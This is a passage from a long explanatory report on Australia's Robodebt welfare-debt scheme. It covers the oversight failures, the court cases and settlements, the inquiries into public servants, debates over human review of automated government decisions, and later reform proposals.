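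Officials repeated the claim inside the department. When Renée Leon became secretary of DHS in October 2017, her briefing paper said that the Ombudsman had found the system could calculate debts accurately, "providing reassurance" that it was consistent with the earlier manual process. The NACC records her evidence that nothing brought to her attention at the time made her doubt the program was lawful. Her staff could have told her that AAT1 had for months been rejecting averaged debts.

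Holmes concluded that the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good". In her view, it gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and protected its supporters from criticism. Its recommendations improved the letters and screens, and some recipients will have avoided false debts as a result. But DHS could answer legal objections by pointing to an independent investigation that had never decided whether the scheme was lawful.

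On 20 July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks QC criticised the Ombudsman for not asking whether the process was lawful. Giving the main lecture at a national conference on administrative law in Canberra, he argued that averaging appeared to conflict with the Social Security Act and suggested that somebody test the matter in the Federal Court. Nine DHS officers had registered to attend. Golightly had suggested that Hutson call the Ombudsman before the conference, because a member of the Ombudsman's staff was also speaking and "further negativity" would not be helpful.

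Maris Stipnieks, a senior DHS lawyer, emailed Musolino these points while Hanks was still speaking. That evening she sent a summary to the office of Kathryn Campbell, then secretary of DHS, saying that none of the criticisms were new and that the media team was watching for coverage. Campbell wrote "Noted Thanks" on a printed copy. Musolino later said she had not specifically instructed anyone to examine whether Hanks was right.

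On 3 April 2019, Commonwealth Ombudsman Michael Manthorpe reported on the program again, announcing that the departments had made "significant progress" on the eight recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). By then, Victoria Legal Aid had done what Hanks suggested.

### The privacy regulator and the tax office

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner regulates how federal agencies handle personal information. A 1990 Act sets strict rules for data matching that uses tax file numbers, which identify Australian taxpayers. For Robodebt, DHS instead matched people by name, date of birth and address under its general powers, and told Glenn that it followed the Office's voluntary guidelines. Even strict enforcement of privacy law might not have changed the debt calculations, because DHS could obtain a person's annual income properly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

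In her preface, reprinted by the Tasmanian Times, Holmes called it disheartening that such institutional checks were ineffective. She also named the Office of Legal Services Coordination, to which agencies must report significant legal issues. That office relies heavily on departments to report their own problems.

The ATO was in a different position because it supplied the data. In January 2017, its officials were discussing with DHS how to improve the information employers reported, including employment dates. Better dates would have prevented only some of the false debts. Holmes had wider concerns about the data exchange. She recommended that the two agencies get legal advice on the whole process and properly document every step (recommendations 16.1 and 16.2).

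### Masterton and Amato

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought the first test case in early 2019 for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse in Melbourne. The government recalculated her debt as zero before the Federal Court could rule on averaging. With no debt left in dispute, the case ended without a decision. DHS had responded similarly to its losses at AAT1, dropping the individual debts while continuing to use averaging.

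The second case was Deanna Amato's. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), DHS had raised a debt of A$2,754 against her after sending letters to an old address. It took her tax refund before she knew the debt existed. DHS later refunded the money, but this time the case continued.

The lawsuit made it much harder for the government to leave the legal question open. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security legislation. His advice was harder to dismiss than a first-tier tribunal ruling or a draft from a private law firm. On 7 November the court received the parties' *Statement of Agreed Facts* (Federal Court of Australia, 2019).

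Later that month the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages. The court made its orders about a week later, on 27 November (Information Age, *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, 2019). The timing suggests that the Solicitor-General's advice and the approaching court date ended the practice, rather than the orders themselves.

The orders were by consent, meaning both sides agreed to them. The government conceded that the debt, the 10 per cent penalty and the seizure of the tax refund were unlawful, and agreed to pay Amato's legal costs and A$92 in interest. The judge therefore never heard the government argue that averaging was lawful, and did not have to write a full judgment on the point.

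Justice Jennifer Davies nevertheless explained why the debt failed. The Canberra Times' *Irrational* quotes the order as stating that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount in each fortnight of the 2012 financial year. Probative material is evidence that tends to prove a fact. Without it, a decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in the amount claimed.

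The court held that an average did not prove what Amato had earned in any fortnight, so DHS could not base her debt on one. It did not find that she owed nothing, or forbid officials to calculate averages. Carney had given essentially the same reason in March 2017, two years and eight months earlier. The orders formally decided only Amato's case. A class action by six other recipients, described in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), took up everyone else's claims.

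From 2015, any recipient with an averaged debt could in principle have gone to the Federal Court. Few people would risk the cost of suing the Commonwealth over a debt of two or three thousand dollars, particularly when DHS could cancel the debt mid-case. Masterton and Amato had the support of a public legal service. In recommendation 12.4, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asks the government to take this work into account when it next considers funding for legal aid commissions and community legal centres.

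## Who was held responsible, and what was repaid?

After the scheme ended, the government refunded the money it had collected through averaging and agreed to pay up to A$660.5 million more to settle a class action. A public service inquiry found that 12 people had breached the code of conduct, but departments could discipline only those who still worked for the government. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but neither was referred to prosecutors.

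### Refunds and the 2021 settlement

The law firm Gordon Legal filed the class action on 19 November 2019, eight days before the orders in Amato's case. The lead applicant was Katherine Prygodicz, a Sydney woman whom the government had twice pursued for more than A$14,000. The government paid most of the refunds in late 2020, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*.

On 11 June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that this sum included legal costs and that the payments were a form of interest on money people had already paid. Recipients who had worried about a debt for years without paying any of it got nothing. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* puts the class at about 400,000 people,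 so the average payment was below A$280. The payments went out in September 2022. The much larger figure in the headline of The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) presumably includes refunds and cancelled debts.

Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". He thought ministers and senior officials should have realised that many recipients do not earn a steady income. He saw little evidence for the class's further allegation that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, and wrote that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

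### The second settlement

The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought permission to appeal against Murphy's approval. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office concerning five senior officials, four from DHS and one from DSS. To win that claim, they would have had to show that the officials acted beyond their powers and either knew the conduct was unlawful and likely to cause harm or were recklessly indifferent to both.

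The two sides reached a deal after mediation in July 2025, before the appeal hearing. That September, Attorney-General Rowland announced compensation of A$475 million, which she described as a record for an Australian class action (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). Justice Jonathan Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 and set aside the orders approving the earlier one (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). The government will also pay up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administering the payments. Class members keep what they received in 2022.

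| Person's situation | What the 2026 settlement offers |
|---|---|
| DHS took money for an averaged debt, and the person owed less than it took, or no recalculated debt replaced it | A$1,750 without proof of loss, or an individual assessment |
| DHS raised an averaged debt but collected nothing, or the person really owed at least as much as it took | A$1,000 on proof that the debt caused loss, or an individual assessment |
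| Someone close to the person died, an averaged debt materially contributed to the death, and the survivor developed a psychiatric illness | An individual assessment |
| DHS sent a letter about a discrepancy and based the debt on income figures the person then supplied | Nothing |

People can receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness through an individual assessment, and there is no cap on aggravated damages. Several people objected that the last group in the table gets nothing. That group is excluded because the legal claim concerned debts based on averages, but some of its members had to search for old payslips just as everyone else did.

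Class members had to register for the new settlement, but not for the first. About 116,000 had done so by 6 March 2026, roughly a third of those eligible. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) gives a later figure of about 125,000. Beach recognised that many in the class were likely to struggle with any bureaucracy, and he accepted late registrations. Still, recipients again bore the consequences of not answering a letter, and any leftover compensation goes back to the government.

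The judge also had to decide how much to pay Omni Bridgeway, which had financed the attempt to reopen the case. It asked for 15 per cent of the compensation, or A$71.25 million. Both the government and the independent barristers appointed to test the settlement argued that the fee should reflect what the company had invested, about A$5.9 million by May 2026. Beach allowed A$35 million, which leaves an average of about A$3,500 for each of the 125,000 people registered. Omni Bridgeway has since appealed, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

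Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, gives only expected payment dates: October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed sums, and from mid-2028 for individual assessments. In September, Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill (OPAX, 2026) to protect the payments from rules that could have reduced them. The income tax exemption needs separate legislation, which the government plans to introduce by mid-2027, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

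### What the scheme cost

Garbutt-Young reports that the program has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That figure probably comes from adding the two settlements to the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts, which gives almost exactly that amount. If so, it overstates the cost, because it includes about A$1 billion in debts that recipients never paid and the government cancelled, and the government was never entitled to that money.

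DHS collected about A$751 million through averaged debts, and the government has refunded nearly all of it, so averaging raised almost nothing. The measure was supposed to provide most of a A$1.7 billion saving, but the settlements may cost up to A$660.5 million, more than a third of that amount. The full cost would also include running the program for four years and then reversing it. Against these costs, the government can count the debts that DHS calculated from recipients' own income figures, which the refunds did not cover.

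### The public service inquiry

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the public service, examined 16 people. Holmes had referred only current employees, because only they could be punished. Ministers and department heads added former employees so that people could not avoid scrutiny by resigning. Some former department heads objected that the law did not allow the inquiry to investigate them, and Parliament amended the law in August 2024.

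On 13 September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, apologised for the part public servants had played in Robodebt and announced that 12 people had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. According to the commission's *Inquiry outcomes*, 42 of the breaches were failures to act with care and diligence. Ten concerned honesty and integrity, and seven concerned false or misleading information.

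De Brouwer named only Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each led DHS. He thought the public needed to know that people with so much power could be held to account. The Australian Public Service Commission upheld six allegations against Campbell. Among other things, she had failed to make sure DHS sought legal advice in 2017, not responded adequately to whistleblowers, and allowed a culture that kept problems from being properly considered. She had also caused averaging to resume in August 2017, when she knew or ought to have known the debts might be inaccurate. The inquiry did not uphold allegations that she had misled Cabinet, stopped the preparation of legal advice, or failed in her legal duties over the PwC contract.

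The inquiry upheld four allegations against Leon. In March 2019, a month before the Ombudsman's favourable follow-up report came out, she told the Ombudsman that the department's legal position on averaging was "not uncertain". She did not correct this after receiving further advice. She also took too long to get the Solicitor-General's opinion and, once she had it, to inform her minister and stop the averaging.

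Leon had 13 breaches and Campbell 12, but these totals are a poor guide to who did more harm. One allegation can count as a breach of several parts of the code, and the allegations against Leon more often involved honesty as well as care.

The Australian Public Service Commission says four serving staff received penalties, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. Its list of recommended penalties includes reprimands for five people, possibly because one retired before the penalty took effect. Campbell, Leon and the other former staff received no penalties, because an agency cannot legally discipline people after they leave. For five years, these former staff must disclose the finding if asked when they apply for public service work. The inquiry noted that in several cases the recommended penalty might well have been dismissal if the person had still been employed.

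### How the NACC came to investigate

Holmes's six referrals reached the NACC on 6 July 2023, in its first week of operation. Its head, Paul Brereton, had already told colleagues that he knew one of the likely subjects well. He said he would leave decisions about that person to a deputy.

Brereton nevertheless took part in the meeting of 19 October 2023 that considered the referrals. Robertson's *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* contains the draft minutes and notes. Brereton argued that a second inquiry would be unlikely to uncover more misconduct and might contradict Holmes on the facts. He also pointed out that the NACC could not provide a remedy itself. After he left the room, the deputy noted that the panel agreed to take no action on the public servants.

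The NACC formalised the decision in April 2024 and announced it on 6 June, prompting hundreds of complaints. Gail Furness, the independent inspector who oversees the NACC, investigated how it had reached the decision. In October she found that Brereton had engaged in "officer misconduct" in handling his conflict of interest. The legal term includes conduct that results from a mistake of law or fact, which was the basis of her finding, so it does not imply that he was dishonest.

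On her recommendation, the NACC referred the question to someone outside its leadership, the former High Court judge Geoffrey Nettle. He decided in February 2025 that all six cases warranted investigation. Deputy commissioner Kylie Kilgour, who had joined after the panel's meeting, ran the inquiry without Brereton's involvement and held 35 days of private hearings.

Kilgour cleared four of the six people (Campbell, Scott Morrison, Annette Musolino and Catherine Halbert), so Brereton was right that a second inquiry might disagree with the first. But it added more than Brereton had expected. The NACC's investigation brought out Serena Wilson's admission that she had probably withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman.

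### Why nobody was prosecuted

Kilgour found that Wilson had misled the Ombudsman and that Mark Withnell had misled DSS. Nettle had earlier identified two offences that might apply to the referrals, one of which carried up to five years in prison. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove beyond reasonable doubt that either Wilson or Withnell had committed an offence.

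The NACC can compel witnesses to answer even if the answers incriminate them, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against the witness. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* calls this protection "use immunity". It stops the state from convicting people with answers it forced them to give. The NACC could therefore rely on Wilson's and Withnell's admissions in its own findings, even though prosecutors could not use them against either person in a criminal court.

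That left prosecutors with documents and other people's memories, both incomplete. To convict Withnell, a jury would have had to decide what he had said at a meeting ten years earlier and why he had said it.

### Responses to the result

The verdict of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, was "grossly disappointing but not surprising". In 2017 the government took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She told Wilson and Brown, in *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair*, that this left her unable to afford medical care for her daughter.

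Some bereaved families spoke during the settlement hearings. Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick had died by suicide after receiving robodebt notices, attended in June 2026. Beach praised their courage and said no sum of money could make up for the suffering.

The government thanked the NACC for its work. In their *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek stressed the harm done to recipients and promised to release Holmes's sealed chapter, which became public the next day. Morrison also welcomed the result. In SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, he said it rejected "false claims" promoted by the Labor government, and he expressed sympathy for those affected.

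Penny Allman-Payne, a Greens senator, complained to The Point that the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free". Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, welcomed the findings but wanted the NACC to be able to hold public hearings whenever they were in the public interest. The NACC must currently also find exceptional circumstances before holding one, and Kilgour had decided that the referrals did not meet that test. She was also concerned that public hearings could prejudice a later trial or unfairly damage witnesses' reputations.

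Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, called the findings "a rare moment of accountability" but said that many of Holmes's recommendations had yet to be enacted. His account and the NACC's more reassuring one can both be true, because the NACC's covered only three groups of recommendations.

### Ministers, officials, designers and staff

The inquiries held ministers and officials to different standards. De Brouwer told public servants that "but I wasn't told" was no excuse and that curiosity should be their default. Kilgour accepted that Morrison had been entitled to rely on his department's advice, and blamed DHS and, above all, DSS for his failure to notice that the Cabinet proposal was misleading. Holmes had judged Morrison more strictly. In passages that Beach quotes, she wrote that he "chose not to inquire" why the legal warning had disappeared, and that he had failed in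 his responsibility as a minister.

Part of the difference is that Kilgour was deciding only whether Morrison was corrupt. She also reasoned that he would probably have spoken up if he had suspected a deception, since discovery would have been politically disastrous. That argument is weaker, because officials also risked discovery, and what they had left out of the proposal did not become public for years.

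Ministers were not subject to any disciplinary body like the Public Service Commission, which dealt with officials. Holmes found that Alan Tudge, as Minister for Human Services, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. He was not among the six people she referred to the NACC.

The strongest findings were against senior officials, who had received the advice and complaints and had the authority to act. Below them, the managers who designed the scheme were responsible for failing to check the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security legislation, a rushed timetable, and Malisa Golightly's pressure on her staff. The programmers who coded the averaging rule were carrying out a decision managers had already made, which officers had first applied by hand. Frontline staff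 had the least power to change that decision, and de Brouwer acknowledged that some had raised proper concerns and been ignored.

Automation made it harder to find anyone responsible for a particular debt. Under the old procedure, a recipient could ask why an officer had been satisfied that the money was owed, but under OCI there might be no such officer. Responsibility for the scheme as a whole was easier to trace, because a few managers had chosen one rule for everyone and left many emails and signed papers. The inquiries struggled mainly to establish what those managers had known and intended, which would have been just as hard to prove if clerks had done every calculation.

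Beach thought automation had worsened a different problem, moral hazard, in which people take risks because others will bear the consequences. Ministers and departments could impose the system on hundreds of thousands of people while remaining "insulated and detached" from the harm. The settlement does little to change that, because the Commonwealth will pay it rather than the officials involved. He thought the Commonwealth could readily have been held liable for its officials' conduct.

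## Would a required human review have prevented it?

A required human review would have prevented most of the false debts if officers had to obtain payroll records before approving each one. If they only had to confirm that the computer had averaged the wages correctly, they would have approved nearly every false debt. But obtaining the records would have cost so much that DHS would have had little reason to run the scheme.

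### Two readings

Holmes wrote that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm Robodebt did. Carney (2026) recounts in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Holmes also drew on a submission from technology lawyers and researchers, who considered human judgment vital in welfare decisions and wanted a person to make the final decision in some cases. Much of the evidence supports Holmes. Under OCI nobody had to open Ms H's file, where an officer would have found the date she left her job, or notice that the program had counted one employer as two.

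The other reading is that a required review would have added an officer's approval to an unlawful calculation and made it look more trustworthy. Under the law, an average was not evidence of fortnightly income, whoever calculated it. In the manual program of 2015–16, a compliance officer handled every case and raised the same kind of debt, and one of the tribunal rulings against DHS concerned debts that staff had raised manually.

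Holmes's reading fits officers' work in 2014, when they could demand payroll records from an employer, while the sceptical reading fits late 2015, when officers no longer asked for those records.

### Green's argument against human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes the general case against relying on a human reviewer. He defines "human oversight" as a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for it. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

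His first objection is that an agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve" and otherwise carrying on as before. Many of these laws also let people request a human review afterwards, but the request has to come from someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right or have the means to use it.

Giving the reviewer real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong. One cause is what psychologists call automation bias, in which people miss problems that a machine does not flag and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as really were. American judges often depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but typically to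 detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Green mentions a more encouraging study, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

None of the documents that call for "meaningful" oversight defines the term. They broadly agree that reviewers should be able to understand how the algorithm works, disagree with its output and consider other information. But in experiments, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more, and training reduced automation bias without removing it.

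Green then argues that a safeguard which does not work can do harm. It reassures the public about a system that nobody would accept without the safeguard, and it gives leaders someone to blame. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, even though the chief and the companies had chosen to use the system.

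Green thinks an agency should fix or stop using an algorithm that needs constant correction or leaves out something the decision requires. He proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any human review it relies on works. This justification would be public, and the agency could not proceed without approval through a democratic process. He accepts that better design might help reviewers somewhat, for instance by having them reach their own view before they see the algorithm's output.

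### Where Robodebt fits the argument

A ban on "solely" automated decisions would not have covered the manual program, because officers did the averaging. Under OCI, an officer would reassess a debt on request, but this kind of after-the-event review, which Green distrusts, helped only people who knew about it and could find evidence. Later versions of the scheme added phone calls, but DHS could still average the income of anyone who did not answer.

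Automation bias explains much less. Most of Green's evidence is about predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. An overseer cannot look up the answer, and the algorithm may well predict more accurately. Robodebt estimated wages that an employer had already paid and had often recorded, so an officer with the payroll records could easily do better than the computer. Staff did not trust the averages too readily, either. Colleen Taylor could sometimes see within 30 seconds that a debt was false, but her managers told her to follow the policy, so training her to be more sceptical of computers would not have helped.

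Blame also fell on different people than Green's argument predicts. The inquiries made their most serious findings about senior officials, and frontline staff largely escaped criticism. While the scheme was running, DHS blamed recipients for supposedly failing to provide their correct income.

### What the old officers did

Compliance officers had prevented false debts for years. The computer gave them a list of discrepancies, and they found out what people had actually earned. In one related program, they closed as many as a quarter of discrepancies after contacting the person. This record is compatible with Green's argument that human review fails, because the officers were not overseeing an algorithm's decision.

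A required review would have needed to preserve that work, which was slow. At the 30,000 reviews a year that DHS thought it could manage, the 866,857 discrepancies in the Budget proposal would have taken nearly 29 years. If the law had required officers to obtain payroll records whenever a letter went unanswered, the proposal would probably have failed on cost before it reached Cabinet, unless ministers had agreed to pay for many more officers. I think this is the most plausible way a human review requirement could have prevented Robodebt.

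To prevent Robodebt, a human review requirement would have had to be specific and set out in legislation. The department had already reinterpreted its own rule that averaging was a last resort, and a rule that called only for "human review" would have been even easier to reinterpret. DHS could have cited the officers of 2015–16 as evidence that it complied.

Even the old procedure was not always lawful, because officers sometimes averaged income after their enquiries failed, and nobody in the department corrected this.

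### Income apportionment

Centrelink made another error in calculating people's income for much longer than Robodebt lasted, mostly in years when compliance officers still investigated debts one at a time. That error is therefore a useful test of what human involvement can catch.

The problem arose when an employer's pay period overlapped two Centrelink fortnights. If Centrelink did not know which days the person had worked, it spread the pay evenly over the pay period, splitting it between the two fortnights. Officials called this income apportionment. In *Lessons in lawfulness* (2023), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that social security law did not permit this, and that the practice went on from at least 2003 until an unrelated change in the law took effect on 7 December 2020.

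The invented rates used earlier show how the error works. A woman can earn A$100 a fortnight before her welfare payment falls by 50 cents for each further dollar. Her employer pays her A$100 for a two-week period that has one week in each of two Centrelink fortnights, but she did all the work in the first week. She also earns A$300 from another job in the second Centrelink fortnight. She should lose nothing in the first fortnight and A$100 in the second. Apportionment moves A$50 of her pay into the second, so she loses A$125. The error can also favour the recipient. If the first job had paid A$280 and she had no second job, apportionment would have reduced her payments by A$40 instead of the correct A$90.

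Apportionment started from pay for a particular pay period, which was usually much shorter than the year Robodebt often averaged over, so its errors were generally smaller. The median affected debt was A$330, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*. The debts were 19 years old on average.

Accounts differ on how far people were responsible. Carney blames Services Australia's computer systems, while DSS describes a method Centrelink used when it lacked details of the days and hours worked. But until 2015, officers investigating overpayments routinely asked for payslips and entered people's earnings themselves. They could follow every step of the old procedure and still produce a debt the law did not support, because the department misunderstood the rule.

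Senator Rex Patrick raised the question in a parliamentary hearing in October 2020, and the tribunal sent two debts back for recalculation the following February. Services Australia and DSS then put about 13,000 reviews on hold and identified another 87,000 potential debts. The agencies did not tell the Ombudsman's office about the legal problem until early 2023, although it had been investigating complaints about those delays since 2021. Anderson found that the lawyers the agencies had consulted still disagreed significantly about how to calculate the debts. He also criticised DSS's instructions to staff, which allowed old debts to be recalculated only if the person asked, so that people who said nothing were likely to keep a wrong debt, as with Robodebt.

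### How the courts and Parliament settled it

The test case concerned Matthew Chaplin, who received youth allowance from July 2014 to June 2015 while working casually at a grocery store. He under-reported his income by reporting his after-tax pay, according to his submissions to the High Court of Australia (2026). The courts had to decide how to recalculate a debt like his when nobody could establish which days he had worked.

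In 2024 a senior tribunal panel ruled against the department's approach. On 15 July 2025 the Full Court of the Federal Court accepted the approach by two judges to one, and the Department of Social Services restarted the debt work it had paused, according to its *Update Secretary's public statement income apportionment*. Chaplin appealed to the High Court, which unanimously dismissed his case on 17 June 2026. If an official cannot tell when someone earned or derived the income, the official must count it in the fortnight the person received it, according to The Lawyer Mag's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* (2026).

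The ruling slightly weakens one argument against Robodebt. Terry Carney argued in 2018 that an official who was unsure whether a person owed money had to find no debt. After *Chaplin*, an official who doesn't know when the person did the work may still find a debt if there is evidence of when the pay arrived. An annual total gives neither date, so the ruling does not justify averaging.

Parliament had meanwhile dealt with the old debts through an Act of December 2025, which treats past decisions as valid even though officials used apportionment (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The Act covers income earned between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020, which suggests that the practice began well before 2003. It expressly does not validate Robodebt's averaging. Affected people can apply for a one-off payment of up to A$600 for each eligible debt, according to the Department of Social Services'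 *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision* (2026).

The government said apportionment was a genuine misinterpretation of the law and had spared recipients paperwork. The first point fairly distinguishes it from Robodebt, which DSS lawyers had warned about in 2014. But Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) describes the result as a large number of unlawful debts, and the remedy was far less generous than the Robodebt refunds.

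Apportionment supports the sceptical reading. Officers handled cases individually for many years, with better evidence than OCI had, yet the unlawful rule stayed in use. They had no particular reason to question it, since it looked like a sensible way to divide a payslip. Holmes's reading can still explain why the damage in each case was smaller than under OCI, because somebody had usually obtained a payslip.

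### A human decision that the law already required

Legislation that calls for human judgment can go unimplemented, as happened in another welfare program. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations. In April 2022 Parliament let officials decide whether to cancel a payment, where cancellation had previously been mandatory. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did not update its computer system, which went on cancelling payments.

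Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under target compliance framework* reports that the Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful in August 2025. The department had taken ten months to pause them after recognising the problem. Parliament had in effect required someone to consider each person's circumstances, but for more than two years the computer cancelled payments without anyone doing so. Green's critics can reasonably say that this shows the harm of having no human in the process, but it also shows that a legal requirement for human review does not ensure that the review happens.

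Around 50 people a quarter lost their payments permanently in this way, but temporary suspensions were much more common. Deloitte counted 194,670 suspensions in one quarter, among 641,135 people subject to the rules, in a review cited by Carney (2026) in *Australian Social Services Scandals*. Deloitte could not give assurance that any part of the system complied with the law.

In December 2025 the department promised that public servants would again always be involved in decisions on penalties. If that promise covers suspensions, and suspensions continue at the earlier rate, officials would have to deal with about 3,000 cases every working day. They probably couldn't examine each one properly without a great many staff. Some of the most severe penalties were due to resume in late October 2026, after what the department described as IT changes and better guidance and training. *‘Flawed and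 dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that advocates doubted the department had fixed the underlying faults.

### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

Holmes made two recommendations about automated decisions across government. In recommendation 17.1, she asked the Commonwealth to consider legislation for a consistent framework governing these decisions. In the same recommendation, she said people affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek review. She also said departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automation and how the process works, and should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

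In recommendation 17.2 she asked the Commonwealth to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would examine technical aspects, fairness, bias and how easy the system is for clients to use.

Neither recommendation would require a person to approve each decision. This is a little surprising given how much weight Holmes put on the loss of the human element, but it avoids the token approval that Green warns about. The reference to business rules is also important because Robodebt used fixed rules, which a framework limited to artificial intelligence would not have covered. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes more generally that automated decisions predate AI and can be as simple as calculating a payment from a formula in legislation.

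In its 2023 response, the government agreed to consider a legal framework. According to Brookes, in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*, it also accepted that the framework should make automation much more transparent and give people clear paths to review. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Carney thought the consultation paper too cautious. It included a question about how to balance transparency against protecting sensitive information about business processes, although Holmes had not qualified her recommendation that way. It also did not address who would monitor and enforce the rules.

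### The federal framework in late 2026

More than three years after Holmes reported, the general framework is still a proposal. Pollock (2026) reports in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing one in July 2026, as part of a set of AI safety priorities. The announcement referred to fair, accurate and transparent decisions, but Carney found too little detail in it to be optimistic.

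Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents it as a way to prevent another Robodebt. Agencies would have to assess the risks of automation, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable, with stronger controls for high-risk uses. They generally could not automate decisions that call for discretion, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill is meant to carry out recommendation 17.2, on audit, as well as 17.1. Bills from independents rarely pass in Australia without government support.

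A narrower duty, added to the Privacy Act by a 2024 amendment, applies from 10 December 2026, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026). Agencies and businesses must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people, or to do something closely connected with making them. Carney points out that this duty might require an agency to report that it uses automation but not how the automation works.

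Parliament has also been making separate rules for particular programs. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that in August 2026 it passed a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability. According to a University of Technology Sydney commentary on the bill as it stood in June (UTS, 2026), a more senior officer would no longer routinely review an automated decision on request, but the head of the agency could step in instead. The government's explanatory memorandum is more reassuring. It says that people keep their rights to review and that the notice of a decision must tell them a computer program made it.

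### Would the reforms have exposed Robodebt?

The table compares the main types of reform with three failures: DHS used an unlawful rule, it stopped collecting payroll records, and officials kept the 2014 legal advice from people who needed it.

| Reform | The averaging rule | The missing payroll records | The 2014 legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that a computer is used | No | No | No |
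| Published business rules and a plain explanation | Yes | Partly, by showing what happened when nobody replied | No |
| Review when a recipient asks | In one case at a time | Yes, for those who asked | No |
| An audit body | Yes, if it examined the program | Yes, if it checked debts against payroll | Only if it could demand legal documents |
| An officer approving each debt | Staff already knew about it | Only if the officer had to obtain them | No |

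Publishing the business rules looks like the most useful of these, particularly if DHS had been required to do it in 2015. Anyone who knew the fortnightly income test could have seen that averaging conflicted with it. But publication would not have obliged DHS to stop using the rules. The Ombudsman and Peter Hanks had both discussed averaging in public by July 2017, and the scheme continued for more than two years after that. Carney says important details stayed hidden even from the lawyers in the Federal Court cases, which may explain some of the delay.

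The audit body might have done more, because it would not have had to wait for a complaint. It could have tested a sample of debts, as Glenn suggested DHS do in 2017. But recommendation 17.2 lists technical quality, fairness, bias and usability but omits whether the decisions are lawful, a question Glenn also did not address.

Nothing in the table would reliably have revealed the 2014 advice. The new rules on sharing legal advice and cooperating with the Ombudsman are more relevant to that problem. The government rejected Holmes's proposal to end the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. Ending it would have helped less than one might expect, because the Robodebt proposal that ministers approved did not mention averaging.

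### Carney's stress test

In his 2026 article, Carney asks whether the reformed system would catch a future program that had all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. This is a demanding test because Robodebt finally ended over its illegality. He concludes that individuals now have better protection, but that the reforms do too little to stop a faulty program from quickly harming many people.

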